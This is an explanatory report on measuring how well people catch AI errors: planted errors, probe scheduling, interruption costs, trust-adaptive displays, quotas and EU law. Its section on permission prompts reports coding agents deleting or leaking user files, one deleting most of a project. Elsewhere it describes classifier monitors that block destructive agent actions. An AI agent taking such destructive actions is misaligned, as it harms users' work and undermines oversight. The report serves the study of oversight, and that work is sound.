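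Weighting each claim by its $L$ gives the share of the money at stake for which handlers knew the source. That share is 75 per cent (£890,000 of £1,190,000), compared with 49 per cent when claims are counted equally. Anyone reporting either figure should state which one it is.

In audits for unnoticed errors, the weighted estimate can jump from week to week. One such error in an audited small claim counts as 50 errors and adds £10,000 to that week's estimated loss. If the auditor finds none the next week, the £10,000 disappears. The company needs many weeks of data before the estimate stabilises.

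The product has to record the selection probability at the time of selection, since nobody can reliably reconstruct it later. Every decision also needs some chance of being selected. If a supervisor adds claims that look suspicious to her, their selection probability is unknown, and the analyst should keep them out of the estimate.

### How many probes a reliable answer takes

Suppose the true catch rate is near 50 per cent and the company wants to know it to within ten percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. The usual formula gives

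$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.10^2} \approx 96$$

A team of 20 people who each see one planted error a week will complete 96 probes in five weeks, while one person will take nearly two years. Narrowing the range to five points would take about 384 probes. If all 96 have to be large claims and the cap allows two a week, the whole team will need 48 weeks.

The calculation treats each probe as separate evidence. If the company shows all 20 people the same planted error each week, it has 100 responses after five weeks but has tested only five errors. If one of the five is very easy, the result will be considerably higher. Giving people different errors of known difficulty avoids this.

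A team that catches 30 errors in a row could still have a miss rate of almost 10 per cent, which in large claims would cost £10,000 a week. This is because even a team that missed 10 per cent of errors would catch 30 in a row about 4 per cent of the time.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) use the same arithmetic in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. They propose that independent auditors question researchers at AI companies about work their AI systems helped produce, to check that somebody understands it. If people fail 25 per cent of such audits, nine random audits have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If they fail 5 per cent, reaching the same chance takes 45 audits. Nobody has tested the proposal, but the arithmetic applies to any random check that people can pass or fail.

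### Judging one person with few probes

Individual scores need far more data than most products can collect. Buser and colleagues define a score's reliability as the share of the variation between people that reflects real differences:

$$\text{Reliability} = \frac{\text{variance of true scores}}{\text{variance of true scores} + \text{variance due to chance}}$$

They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally 0.9, before a score has consequences such as compulsory training. At their airport, reaching 0.8 required an average of 214 planted images per screener in half a year, and reaching 0.9 required 481. In the last half-year, 82 per cent of screeners had not seen enough images for 0.8, and none had seen enough for 0.9. An office worker who sees one planted error a week would need about four years to reach 214.

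Collecting results for longer helps only if the planted errors are hard enough to show differences between people. Hofer and Schwaninger compared screeners' detection rates on odd and even days. For checked baggage, where planted bombs were fairly difficult to spot, the two rates correlated at 0.70 after one month and 0.94 after 16. For cabin baggage, where almost everyone did very well, the correlation was only 0.33 after seven months.

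Partial pooling is a way to use a few results from one person without taking them at face value. It combines the person's own catch rate with the team's, and gives more weight to her own as the evidence grows:

$$\text{Estimate} = r \times \text{own rate} + (1-r) \times \text{team rate}$$

The weight $r$ is the reliability defined above. If the team catches 50 per cent of planted errors and individuals' true rates have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the variance of true scores is 0.01. For a handler who catches one error out of five, the variance due to chance is about 0.25 ÷ 5, or 0.05, so $r$ is 0.01 ÷ 0.06, or about 0.17. Her observed catch rate is 20 per cent, but her estimated rate is 45 per cent. If she caught ten out of 50, $r$ would be 0.67 and the estimate would be 30 per cent. She would need 100 probes for a reliability of 0.8.

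Partial pooling can be unfair in the other direction, because it makes a careless handler look nearly average until there is enough evidence against her. It also assumes that the team rate is a sensible guess for someone the company knows little about, so new recruits and specialists with ten years' experience probably need separate averages. The company must also estimate how much people really differ, which is difficult with five probes each. Partial pooling works equally well for classes of decision, where the estimate for a rare type of claim can use the average for similar types.

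### Why low-stakes work still needs some probes

Three of the 20 probes go to small claims because the insurer doesn't know the catch rate there either. Without them, the weekly loss from small claims could be anything from nothing to £19,000. It could also change without anyone noticing, for example if fraudsters learned that the insurer looks closely only at large claims and began to submit several small ones.

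Concentrating on the riskiest cases is an effective way to find errors. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), reviewing the 5 per cent of hiring decisions with the highest bias scores found 55 per cent of the candidates harmed by bias, compared with 6 per cent for a random selection of the same size. But calculating the 55 per cent required knowing about all the harmed candidates. An employer that reviewed only the top 5 per cent would not know how many it had missed.

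A fixed ranking can also miss one kind of error entirely. Park and colleagues rank answers by multiplying the chance that an answer is wrong by how easily a reviewer could correct it and how much it matters, then dividing by the cost of a review. They tested this on 720 answers, half of them wrong, with enough capacity to review a fifth. The ranking selected about 102 errors that could be corrected from the available evidence, while ranking by risk alone selected about 43. Yet in one detailed run, it selected none of the 60 answers that exaggerated the scope of a finding, because those were hard to correct. The test used no human reviewers, so it doesn't show how many errors people would have corrected.

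A random share of checks on apparently safe work covers this gap. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, give a method that sends every AI decision below a confidence threshold to an expert and spot-checks the others with a small probability $\gamma$. It divides each error found by the probability of the check that found it, as in the Horvitz–Thompson formula, and moves the threshold up or down so that the share of errors escaping review stays close to a target. The gap between that share and the target is at most

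$$\frac{1/\eta + 1/\gamma}{\text{expected number of AI errors so far}}$$

where $\eta$ sets how far the threshold moves after each error. With $\eta$ at 0.1 and one spot check in 20, the numerator is 30. In a claims office with 100 AI errors a week, the guarantee is useless after one week, when the gap could be 30 percentage points, but it is down to one point after 30 weeks. With one spot check in 100, it would still be 3.7 points. The guarantee weakens when spot checks or errors are rare, however good the confidence scores look.

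Gibbs and colleagues assume that the expert corrects every error she reviews, but planted errors cast doubt on that assumption. If the system lets 10 per cent of errors skip review and reviewers catch only half of the rest, 55 per cent of the errors get through. A company using such a system should therefore plant errors among the cases it sends to reviewers.

Random checks are useful only if they stay random. Bodkin and colleagues would let auditors choose most of their audits by importance or warning signs, and cancel an audit if the preparation shows that people clearly understood the work, unless it was selected at random. A company needs the same rule for low-stakes probes, because a busy team will otherwise drop the ones that seem least worthwhile. Chan and colleagues suggest checking random samples of AI-generated work and reporting the defects by severity and by how much human review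 the work had received. An insurer that did this could see whether errors in small claims were becoming more common before they became expensive.

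## Timing probes so that they neither disrupt nor become predictable

The claims office can now run five planted errors and 44 question probes a week, and the product has to schedule them. If it tests every fiftieth claim, handlers will learn the pattern and read those claims with unusual care. The measured catch rate will then describe only the claims they expected to be tests.

Probes can become predictable even when their timing is random. Suppose a handler decides 50 claims a week and the product tests her on exactly one, chosen at random. The first claim has a 2 per cent chance of being the test. If 40 claims have gone by without one, the chance for the next claim is 10 per cent, and if 49 have, the last claim must be the test. A handler who is tested on Monday can relax until the following week because she won't be tested again before then.

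### A constant chance per decision

The product can avoid this by making a fresh random draw at every eligible decision, with the same probability $p$ each time. The chance of going $k$ decisions without a probe is $(1-p)^k$. If $T$ is the number of decisions until the next probe, then

$$P(T = k+1 \mid T > k) = \frac{(1-p)^k\,p}{(1-p)^k} = p$$

The $k$ cancels out, so the time since the last probe tells the user nothing about when the next one will come. The table compares four schedules that all average one probe in 50 decisions:

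| Schedule | Chance on the next decision, just after a probe | Chance after 40 decisions without one |
|---|---|---|
| Every fiftieth decision | 0% | 0%, then 100% on the fiftieth |
| One per 50-claim week, at random | 0% for the rest of that week | 10% |
| 1 in 50 on every decision | 2% | 2% |
| None for 20 decisions, then 1 in 30 | 0% | 3.3% |

A constant chance produces uneven gaps. At 1 in 50, about 18 per cent of probes come within ten decisions of the previous one, while 5 per cent come after more than 150. Users who get two in a morning may complain. A minimum gap, as in the last row, is the obvious remedy, but the handler then knows that, on average, 20 of every 50 decisions can't be probes. If she catches 60 per cent of errors when a probe is possible and 40 per cent when it isn't, the probes will measure a catch rate of 60 per cent, although her true rate is 52 per cent.

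A daily cap has the same drawback, which matters more the more often users reach the cap. If a handler decides ten claims a day, each with a 1 in 50 chance of a probe, a cap of one probe a day rules out probes on about 9 per cent of her decisions. If the chance is 1 in 5, it rules them out on 55 per cent. Lowering the probability is better, with the cap kept for rare clusters of probes. Even then, the product should reduce the chance after the cap to, say, a fifth of its usual value rather than to zero, so that the weighted estimates still cover every decision.

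If high-stakes work has a higher chance of being probed, handlers may learn that large claims are more often tests, but they can't predict which ones. Their attention may still vary with the time since the last probe, because someone who has just missed a planted error may read the next few files more closely. An analyst can check for this by comparing catch rates soon after a probe with those much later.

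### What an interruption costs

A question that interrupts a handler halfway through a file does more harm than just taking up the time needed to answer it. In *On the need for attention-aware systems*, Bailey and Konstan (2006) gave 50 people short tasks such as adding four numbers, counting words and filling in a form. During two of every three tasks, half the participants were interrupted midway to pick a title for a news story or decide what to do with some shares. The other half got the same extra work between tasks.

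Bailey and Konstan found that interrupted tasks took 3 to 27 per cent longer, not counting the interruption itself. The slowdown was largest for counting words and smallest for filling in forms. They found no slowdown when the interruption came between tasks. Participants were also more annoyed by interruptions during a task than between tasks, and their anxiety rose about twice as much over the session.

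In Bailey and Konstan's study, people interrupted midway through tasks made 0.22 errors per task, compared with 0.11 for the others. They made as many errors on their uninterrupted tasks as on their interrupted ones. Bailey and Konstan suggest that these participants were reserving some attention for the next interruption. If so, unpredictable probes could harm work even on tasks where no probe appears.

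The effect is probably much smaller in a claims office, where handlers would get a question after about 4 per cent of claims. The group that got its extra work between tasks also had a lot of it, but made half as many errors. A company can therefore reduce the risk by promising to ask questions only between claims and keeping that promise.

Some moments within a task are also better for interrupting than others. In *If Not Now, When?*, Adamczyk and Bailey (2004) asked 25 people to mark the natural breaks in recordings of computer tasks, then interrupted 16 others as they edited documents, summarised videos and searched the web. Interruptions at the predicted best moments, such as just after someone finished an edit, caused 43 per cent less annoyance than those at random moments and 56 per cent less than those at the predicted worst moments.

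Iqbal and Bailey (2005), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Mental Workload as a Predictor of Opportune Moments*, used models based on pupil size, which increases with mental effort, to choose when to interrupt people. Their 12 participants took 2.1 seconds to resume work when interrupted at a low-effort boundary between steps, 5.7 seconds at a random moment and 6.7 seconds at a high-effort boundary. In document editing, the best boundary was between the last edit and saving the file, and the worst was between placing the cursor and typing. The best and worst moments were often only seconds apart, so waiting for a better moment would often delay a probe only slightly.

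The content of the interruption matters too. *Effects of Instant Messaging Interruptions on Computing Tasks* (2000) reports that people took longer to deal with messages unrelated to their task, and longer to resume work afterwards. A question about the claim a handler has just decided should therefore disturb her less than one about last week's. The paper also reports that interruptions increased completion times most when people were evaluating something, which is what a handler does when she checks a recommendation. Cutrell, Czerwinski and Horvitz found that people were more likely to forget what they were looking for if a message arrived early in a search.

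These are small laboratory studies from about twenty years ago, with tasks that often took well under a minute. Someone who has spent 20 minutes working through a disputed claim may need far more than six seconds to regain their train of thought. The exact figures may not apply to office work, but the advantage of waiting for a boundary probably does.

### A scheduler in six steps

Random selection and convenient delivery are compatible if the product keeps them separate. It chooses the decision at random and then waits for a suitable moment to ask about it:

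1. **Check eligibility.** When the handler opens a claim, the product checks that it can score a question about the AI's output and that the claim isn't an emergency.
2. **Look up the probability.** The chance depends on the stakes, for example 1 in 2 for a large claim and 1 in 50 for a small one.
3. **Apply the cap.** If the handler has already had two questions that day, the product divides the chance by five.
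4. **Draw.** The product generates a random number between 0 and 1 and selects the claim if the number is below the final probability.
5. **Wait for a boundary.** The question appears after the handler submits her decision and before the next file opens. If she logs off first, the product cancels it and records that.
6. **Log everything.** For each eligible claim, selected or not, the product saves the final probability, the result of the draw, the time of any question and the response.

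The draw comes before the handler decides, so her decision can't affect whether the product selects the claim. The log in step 6 has to include the claims the product didn't select, because the analyst will need them for comparison.

Planted errors need a separate draw with much lower probabilities, about 1 in 25 for large claims and 1 in 317 for small ones. They don't interrupt anything, because they arrive in the queue like any other claim. In forecasting, a suitable time to ask a question is just after the planner saves a forecast. With a coding agent, it could be just after the programmer accepts or rejects the result of a finished task.

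### Frequent questions and long questions

Psychologists have long questioned people at unpredictable times. In experience sampling, a phone or watch prompts participants several times a day to report what they are doing or how they feel. In *The Effects of Sampling Frequency and Questionnaire Length*, Eisele, Vachon and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 163 students to receive a questionnaire of 30 or 60 items three, six or nine times a day for two weeks. Students given the longer questionnaire reported more burden, gave fewer answers and answered more carelessly. The researchers found no such effects from asking more often.

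Probes can be much more frequent if each is a single question. *μEMA* (Intille, Haynes and colleagues, 2016) compared 19 people who answered one-tap questions on a smartwatch with 14 who answered conventional sets of questions on a phone. Over four weeks, the watch interrupted people about eight times as often, yet they responded to a larger share of prompts and found them less distracting. Because the watch itself might have explained these results, *Microinteraction Ecological Momentary Assessment Response Rates* (Ponnada, Haynes and colleagues, 2017) tested conventional sets of questions on a watch. Response rates were no better than on a phone, which suggests that the short format made the difference.

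For a product, this favours asking one question at a time over a monthly quiz of ten. But participants in these studies had volunteered to answer questions, and they mostly reported on themselves. "Are you sitting down?" takes less thought than "Which of these documents did the AI open?", and managers have no interest in the answer. A question probe may therefore be a burden even if answering it takes only one tap.

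### The friction budget

Friction is easier to limit when the company puts a number on it. If a user gets $n$ probes a week, each of which takes $a$ seconds to answer and $r$ seconds to recover from, the time cost is

$$\text{Friction per week} = n \times (a + r)$$

Bailey and Konstan's participants took an average of 26 seconds to read a news summary and choose its title, which is a reasonable stand-in for a question that requires some reading. With the resumption times from Iqbal and Bailey, and assuming that a one-tap question takes five seconds, the budget for an office with 20 handlers would be:

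| Probes | Number a week | Answering | Resuming | Total for the office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions at random moments | 44 | 26 s | 5.7 s | 23 minutes |
| Reading questions at boundaries | 44 | 26 s | 2.1 s | 21 minutes |
| One-tap questions at boundaries | 44 | 5 s | 2.1 s | 5 minutes |
| Planted errors | 5 | 5 or 20 minutes | – | 55 minutes |

Reading questions asked at boundaries and planted errors together take 76 minutes a week, or just under four minutes per handler. Waiting for a boundary saves only two minutes, while shortening the questions saves 16. The better reason to wait is to avoid annoying handlers and causing mistakes. The earlier loss estimates put the average cost of a wrong payment to the insurer at £1,190, so if badly timed questions led to even one more wrong payment a week, it would cost far more than the handlers' time.

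The formula also leaves out people who stop answering. Iqbal and Bailey warn that users shut off systems they don't find useful. If a quarter of handlers turn questions off, the company has to ask 59 questions to get 44 answers, and all 59 go to the handlers who still answer, which may lead more of them to turn questions off.

Missing answers also bias the results. Suppose 15 handlers keep their probes on and catch 55 per cent of planted errors, while the five who turned them off would have caught 30 per cent. The company will measure 55 per cent, but the office's true rate is about 49. The company should set limits in advance on the time probes take and the share of questions left unanswered, for instance five minutes per person per week and 10 per cent. If the probes exceed either limit, it should ask less often or shorten the questions.

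### When products ask too often

Permission prompts for coding agents show what happens without such a budget. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that 15 of 21 agent products ask users to approve actions while the agent works. In the paper's example, a single request to reorganise some login code can trigger dozens of prompts.

Many users respond by turning the prompts off. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, for example by deleting or leaking them. In 80 of the reports, one cause was that the user had let the agent act without asking. One user turned off deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project.

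These figures don't establish how much automatic approval adds to the risk, because nobody knows how many sessions used it without trouble. Only 158 of the reports describe confirmed harm, and the rest describe demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. People are also more likely to post about a disaster than about a session where nothing went wrong.

Interviews help explain why users stop reading. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", and another described skipping review when he had three hours to deliver. Of the 107 people who answered the questions about permissions, 34 per cent said they had become less careful over time and 21 per cent said they approved requests by default. The true shares may well be higher, since few people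 like to admit this.

Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver, so a product shouldn't treat it as a lasting preference. A user who has clicked "allow" 50 times may not have decided that the next request is safe. *From Delegation to Action Approval* reports that even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without a close look.

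Developers seem willing to answer prompts that matter, since 65 per cent in the same survey wanted agents to check with them before changing critical or sensitive code. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds back an agent's changes until the user reviews them together at the end, and prompts the user during the work only about sensitive access. On 112 routine tasks, it needed fewer interactions with the user, and agents succeeded as often as before. This moves most of the questions to a task boundary, though users may rush through a long list of changes at the end.

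A company that measures attention in such a product should avoid adding more prompts. It can plant an error in the text of a prompt that would have appeared anyway, as Anthropic did, and ask questions only when the agent has finished. This still leaves out everyone who has turned the prompts off. The company should report how many people that is, because the catch rate covers only users who still see prompts.

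### Convenient moments and weak attention

Holding probes for quiet periods can make users look more attentive than they are, because people probably miss the most errors when they are tired or hurried. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session.

The product should let planted errors arrive at any point in the working day, including the last half-hour before a deadline, because they take the place of ordinary work. It should also choose which claim to ask about at any time, but hold the question only until the handler finishes that claim. A few minutes later she is still in roughly the same state, whereas a question asked the next morning tests her memory.

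Letting users postpone questions reduces disruption, but it can reintroduce the bias if they skip more questions when they are busy. Suppose the product asks ten questions on quiet days, and handlers answer all of them and get eight right. It asks another ten on busy days, when handlers would get five right if they answered them all, but they answer only four and get two right. The measured score is ten out of 14, or 71 per cent, when it should be 13 out of 20, or 65 per cent. If the log includes workload, the analyst can correct the estimate to 65 per cent by counting each busy-day answer two and a half times. This works only if handlers would do as well on the busy-day questions they skip as on the ones they answer.

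Probes are harder to time in long agent tasks, because the only clear boundary may come after an hour's work. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming everything at the end, since an early mistake can spoil every later step. These confirmation points would also suit a question probe, because the programmer already has to look at the agent's work there and can still remember what it did.

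Because the scheduler leaves out emergencies, a hospital should review a random sample of emergencies later and state that its probe results don't cover them.

### Measuring what the probes do to the work

Because the scheduler selects claims at random, the analyst can also test whether a question affects how handlers treat the next claim. The test compares claims that follow a question with claims that follow an eligible claim for which no question was drawn. Health researchers call this design a micro-randomised trial. If handlers take longer over the next claim after a question, or accept more recommendations, the question is the likely cause. The analyst has to make the comparison within each class, because the product asks about large claims far more often than small ones.

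Over 12 weeks, the office would ask 528 questions. If the time per claim has a standard deviation of ten minutes, the estimated effect of a question on the time taken for the next claim would have a standard error of about half a minute. The company could therefore detect a delay of a minute or more, but not the few seconds that Iqbal and Bailey measured in the laboratory. With an acceptance rate of 93 per cent, the standard error for a change in acceptance would be about 1.3 percentage points.

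This comparison can't detect the effect of expecting interruptions, which Bailey and Konstan thought caused the extra errors. A handler who might get a question at any time has the same reason to expect interruptions whether or not one has just appeared. To measure that effect, the company has to create periods when she knows no questions will come.

An insurer could randomly assign each handler to weeks with and without questions, and tell the handler each week which kind it is. Planted errors would continue at the same rate, so that only the questions differ. Reviewers who don't know which week a claim came from would check a random sample of claims from each kind of week.

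Suppose handlers normally get 7 per cent of claims wrong and the reviewers check 500 claims of each kind. The difference between the two error rates would have a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. The review would easily detect a doubling like the one in the laboratory, from 7 to 14 per cent, but could miss a rise to 8 per cent. In an office with 1,000 claims a week, that smaller rise would mean ten more wrong decisions weekly. A company that can't afford a larger review should therefore start with few questions and add more gradually.

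## Acting on the measurements without corrupting them

Suppose the probes and audits show that the claims office catches half of the AI's errors. The company could redesign the screen, improve the AI, ask for fewer approvals or stop depending on handlers to catch errors. To choose between these, it has to find out why handlers miss the other half.

### Matching the response to the pattern

| Pattern | What to check first | Likely response |
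|---|---|---|
| Low catch rate, high acceptance rate | Do specialists find the errors in the same files? | Change the display, or ask handlers to review fewer, riskier outputs |
| High false rejection rate | Which correct outputs do handlers reject, and why? | Show the evidence for the recommendation and the AI's record on similar claims |
| Many overrides because "the AI lacked information I have" | Do audits show that the handlers were right? | Give the AI the missing information |
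| Low catch rate despite training | Do handlers have the time and authority to disagree? | Remove the obstacle, rotate reviewers or replace the check |

If specialists find an error that handlers missed, a better display may help, such as one that shows the addresses on the invoice and the policy side by side. If specialists miss it too, the company needs a better AI or better evidence.

Suppose a new display raises Team A's catch rate from 50 to 70 per cent. Handlers may have become better at recognising errors, but the display's warnings may also have made them more suspicious of all recommendations. If their $d'$ stayed at 2.0, their false rejection rate would rise from 2.2 to about 7 per cent. In 1,000 outputs, they would catch 20 more errors and reject about 41 more correct recommendations. The company should give the new display to a random half of the handlers and measure both rates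 before deciding whether to adopt it.

If handlers often have information the AI lacks, the remedy depends on where that information is. If it comes from telephone calls, the insurer can let the AI read the call notes. Until the AI can read them, the screen can list the documents it used. If auditors find that the information was already in the file, the developers have to fix the model.

More training helps only if handlers don't know how to find errors, and it can't help those whose managers forbid overrides. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes such a case. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or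 banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

Rotation helps with fatigue, so shorter stints should help a team that catches 60 per cent of planted errors early in a shift and 30 per cent late, but probably not one that catches 40 per cent all day. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed planted error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They haven't tested this, and one miss is a weak reason to act, since even a handler who catches 90 per cent of errors misses one in ten. They also suggest moving people between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, which helps handlers keep their skills and shows the company how well they decide without the AI.

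### Adapting help to the user's trust

The right display may also depend on how much the user trusts the AI. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested whether an AI could reduce both overreliance and underreliance by changing what it showed people based on their level of trust.

Each participant worked through 30 problems. For each one, they answered alone, saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, and then answered again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Members of the public answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed invented patients. The AI was simulated, so the researchers could control how often it was right.

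When doctors' trust in the AI was high, they accepted 26 per cent of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8 per cent when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68 per cent of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40 per cent when it was higher. Across the tasks, the correlation between trust and how often people switched to the AI's answer was between 0.80 and 0.95. This is much stronger than in the questionnaire studies, partly because the researchers averaged all the decisions made at each trust level, which hides much of the variation between people and problems. A trust rating would predict a single decision far less well.

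The researchers then randomly assigned people to different versions of the AI, with 30 members of the public or 20 doctors in each group:

| What the AI did | When | Result at those moments |
|---|---|---|
| Explained why its answer might be right | Trust below 5 | Underreliance fell by 13 to 31 per cent |
| Gave reasons why its answer might be wrong | Trust above 8 | Overreliance fell by 10 to 23 per cent |
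| Made the user wait ten seconds before the final decision | Trust above 8 | Overreliance fell |
| Showed "The AI is thinking..." for ten seconds before its answer | Trust below 5 | Little effect |

Final decisions also became more accurate with both kinds of explanation. Showing the same explanations on every problem worked less well, and always showing supporting explanations made doctors less accurate. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who always see explanations come across many misleading ones and stop trusting them.

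The method also worked with a real language model, Llama 3.1. On problems where the person and the AI first disagreed, underreliance fell from 65.1 to 44.4 per cent when trust was low, and overreliance fell from 56.4 to 42.4 per cent when trust was high. Even with the adaptation, people with high trust abandoned their own answer for a wrong one in more than two out of five of these cases.

Explanations alone may not have produced the gains. In the experiments with the simulated AI, people who saw a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before deciding, and the wait may have helped. The explanations could also change later trust ratings, so the low-trust moments in the two groups may not be fully comparable.

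A claims office would have more trouble using the method, because handlers seldom learn the correct answer and the product has no measure of how much they trust it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from the history of each session. The best estimates correlated at only 0.51 with the ratings people gave, and all five methods were poor at identifying moments of high or low trust. The insurer could ask handlers directly, but this would interrupt their work. A simpler option is to show reasons for doubt on the types of claim where probes have found a low catch rate. This doesn't require knowing how much handlers trust the product, but the experiments didn't test this option.

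### Replacing a human check

Anthropic responded to its low catch rate by removing most of the prompts. In auto mode, a separate classifier checks each action before Claude takes it and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. Claude then looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the product returns to manual approval. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans.

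There is a strong case for replacing routine prompts, because the classifier caught far more of the planted dangerous commands than Anthropic's testers did, and the prompts interrupt people's work. The same reasoning applies to Team B, whose overrides made its decisions less accurate than the AI's own. An insurer with a team like that should stop asking the team to approve every claim and have specialists review the large ones.

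Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. An engineer who reviews two such changes a week can spend half an hour on each, and she may have information that the classifier lacks, such as that the payroll will run that evening. The testers caught only about 5 per cent of the commands that the classifier missed, but they had been clicking through routine prompts.

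Suppose 100 dangerous production changes reach the classifier and it lets 11 through. If engineers catch 5 per cent of those, their review will stop about one in 200 dangerous changes. If they catch 60 per cent, it will stop about one in 15. A company can estimate the real catch rate by planting errors among the high-stakes changes the classifier approved. If the rate is very low, the company should redesign the review, for instance by having two engineers examine each change separately.

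### How targets spoil the measures

Mitchell and colleagues warn that measures of human oversight are subject to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people have to meet a target for it. Targets can also damage the review itself. From 2016 to 2019, an Australian system nicknamed Robodebt compared tax and welfare records and issued debt notices to people who had supposedly been overpaid. Staff were responsible for checking the notices, but according to the EDPS, many processed them without a proper review because managers set targets for the number issued.

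Requiring more overrides would cause a different problem. Suppose a manager notices that the AI is wrong 10 per cent of the time and tells Team A to override 10 per cent of its outputs. The team already makes 70 overrides per 1,000 outputs, so it needs another 30. If it picks them at random from the outputs it would have accepted, it will catch one or two more errors and reject about 28 more correct recommendations:

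| | Before the quota | After the quota |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 7% | 10% |
| Catch rate | 50% | 52% |
| False rejection rate | 2.2% | 5.4% |
| Final decisions right | 93% | 90% |

The team has met its target but is now hardly more accurate than the AI alone.

A minimum review time is just as easy to satisfy. If every claim has to stay open for two minutes, a handler can open one and answer email until the time is up. The company can then no longer tell from the log who approved a file after two seconds, which was the most useful thing about review times. The ten-second pause in *Adjust for Trust* reduced overreliance, but it appeared only at moments of high trust, in a short study. A company that wants to try a pause should judge it by the catch rate and leave time on screen out of handlers' targets.

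Scoring individual handlers on planted errors gives them a reason to look for the probes instead of real errors. They may tell one another about the invoice with the wrong address, or learn that invented claims have unusual policy numbers. The company can detect this by comparing how often handlers catch planted errors with how often they catch the real errors found in blind audits. If the first rate rises from 50 to 80 per cent while the second stays at 50, handlers have probably learned to recognise the probes. This comparison works only if the company keeps the audit results out of bonuses and targets too.

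Removing the incentives that discourage careful review is safer than adding a new target. Mitchell and colleagues would drop productivity targets that penalise scrutiny and make sure reviewers don't benefit when an output is approved. A claims handler whose bonus depends on how many cases she closes has a reason to accept whatever the AI recommends.

### Team results and individual results

Most products should report results for teams rather than individuals, because few can run enough probes to judge one person fairly, and the whole team often shares the cause of a miss. If 12 out of 20 handlers miss the same wrong address, the company should examine the screen before the handlers. The EDPS similarly argues that after an accident in which an operator missed a critical alert, investigators should ask why the system produced more alerts than anyone could manage, and why the procedures didn't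 help her respond in time.

Team averages can hide large differences. A team that catches 50 per cent of errors might consist of 20 people who each catch half, or of ten who catch everything and ten who catch nothing. The first team may need a better display, while in the second, the ten who catch nothing may need help. An analyst can study the spread without giving managers names, if the team is large enough that they can't guess who is who.

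Individual results are necessary where one person's competence is the safeguard. An airport screener may be the only person who looks at a bag, so a high team average doesn't protect passengers from a screener who misses most weapons. The same is true of a radiologist who reads scans alone or an engineer who can approve a production change without a second signature.

For these jobs, a separate competence test is fairer than a score based on occasional probes. The employer can announce the test date, include enough cases of known difficulty, and offer training and a second attempt to anyone who fails. Because the daily probes then have no personal consequences, staff have less reason to try to spot them. The employer still needs both, because a scheduled test measures what people can do when they are trying, while unexpected probes also measure how carefully they work day to day.

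A company can also show each handler her own results privately, so that she can learn from the errors she missed. It should show her how uncertain her score is, because someone who happens to catch all five planted errors may otherwise conclude that she can be less careful.

### Consent and deception

Planted errors deceive people, if only for a few minutes, so staff should know in advance that some outputs will be false and roughly how often. They should also know what the product records, who can see the results and how long the company keeps them, but they don't need to know which outputs are false. A general notice may make people somewhat more careful, but most of Anthropic's testers missed the dangerous command despite knowing that they were being evaluated. The company should keep the notice in place permanently so that results from different months are comparable.

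An employee may feel unable to refuse her employer, so a signed consent form isn't enough. The company should discuss the programme with staff or their representatives before it starts, and give people a way to object to a particular probe. Revealing each planted error immediately also keeps the deception short.

Managers should not discipline handlers for missing planted errors. The EDPS points out that people can exercise real control over a system only if they don't fear consequences for overriding it. A handler who worries that a miss will count against her may reject anything doubtful, which would raise the false rejection rate.

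The deception should not affect anyone outside the company, which is another reason to use closed or invented claims. The product should remove the policyholder's name and other identifying details from any closed claim it copies. Even invented cases take time away from real ones. That hardly matters for five claims a week, but a busy emergency department should test its doctors in simulations outside their shifts.

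### What European law requires

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission, consolidated text as of 27 July 2026) requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely, among other things. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers who consider two checks disproportionate can exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities from this requirement.

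These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed fields, such as employment, education and access to essential services | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems embedded in products covered by EU safety law | – | 2 August 2028 |

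According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations that use high-risk systems will also have to provide competent human oversight, monitor how the system operates and keep its logs for at least six months. Employers will have to tell affected workers and their representatives that the system is in use. Because employment is one of the listed fields, an AI tool that scores handlers on how well they review recommendations could count as high-risk, even if the tool that makes the recommendations does not.

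The duty concerning automation bias may achieve little on its own. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the duty would be difficult to enforce and that the Act, by focusing on providers, doesn't adequately address design and working conditions as causes of the bias. The Polish advisers, for example, could have known all about automation bias and still been unable to override the algorithm.

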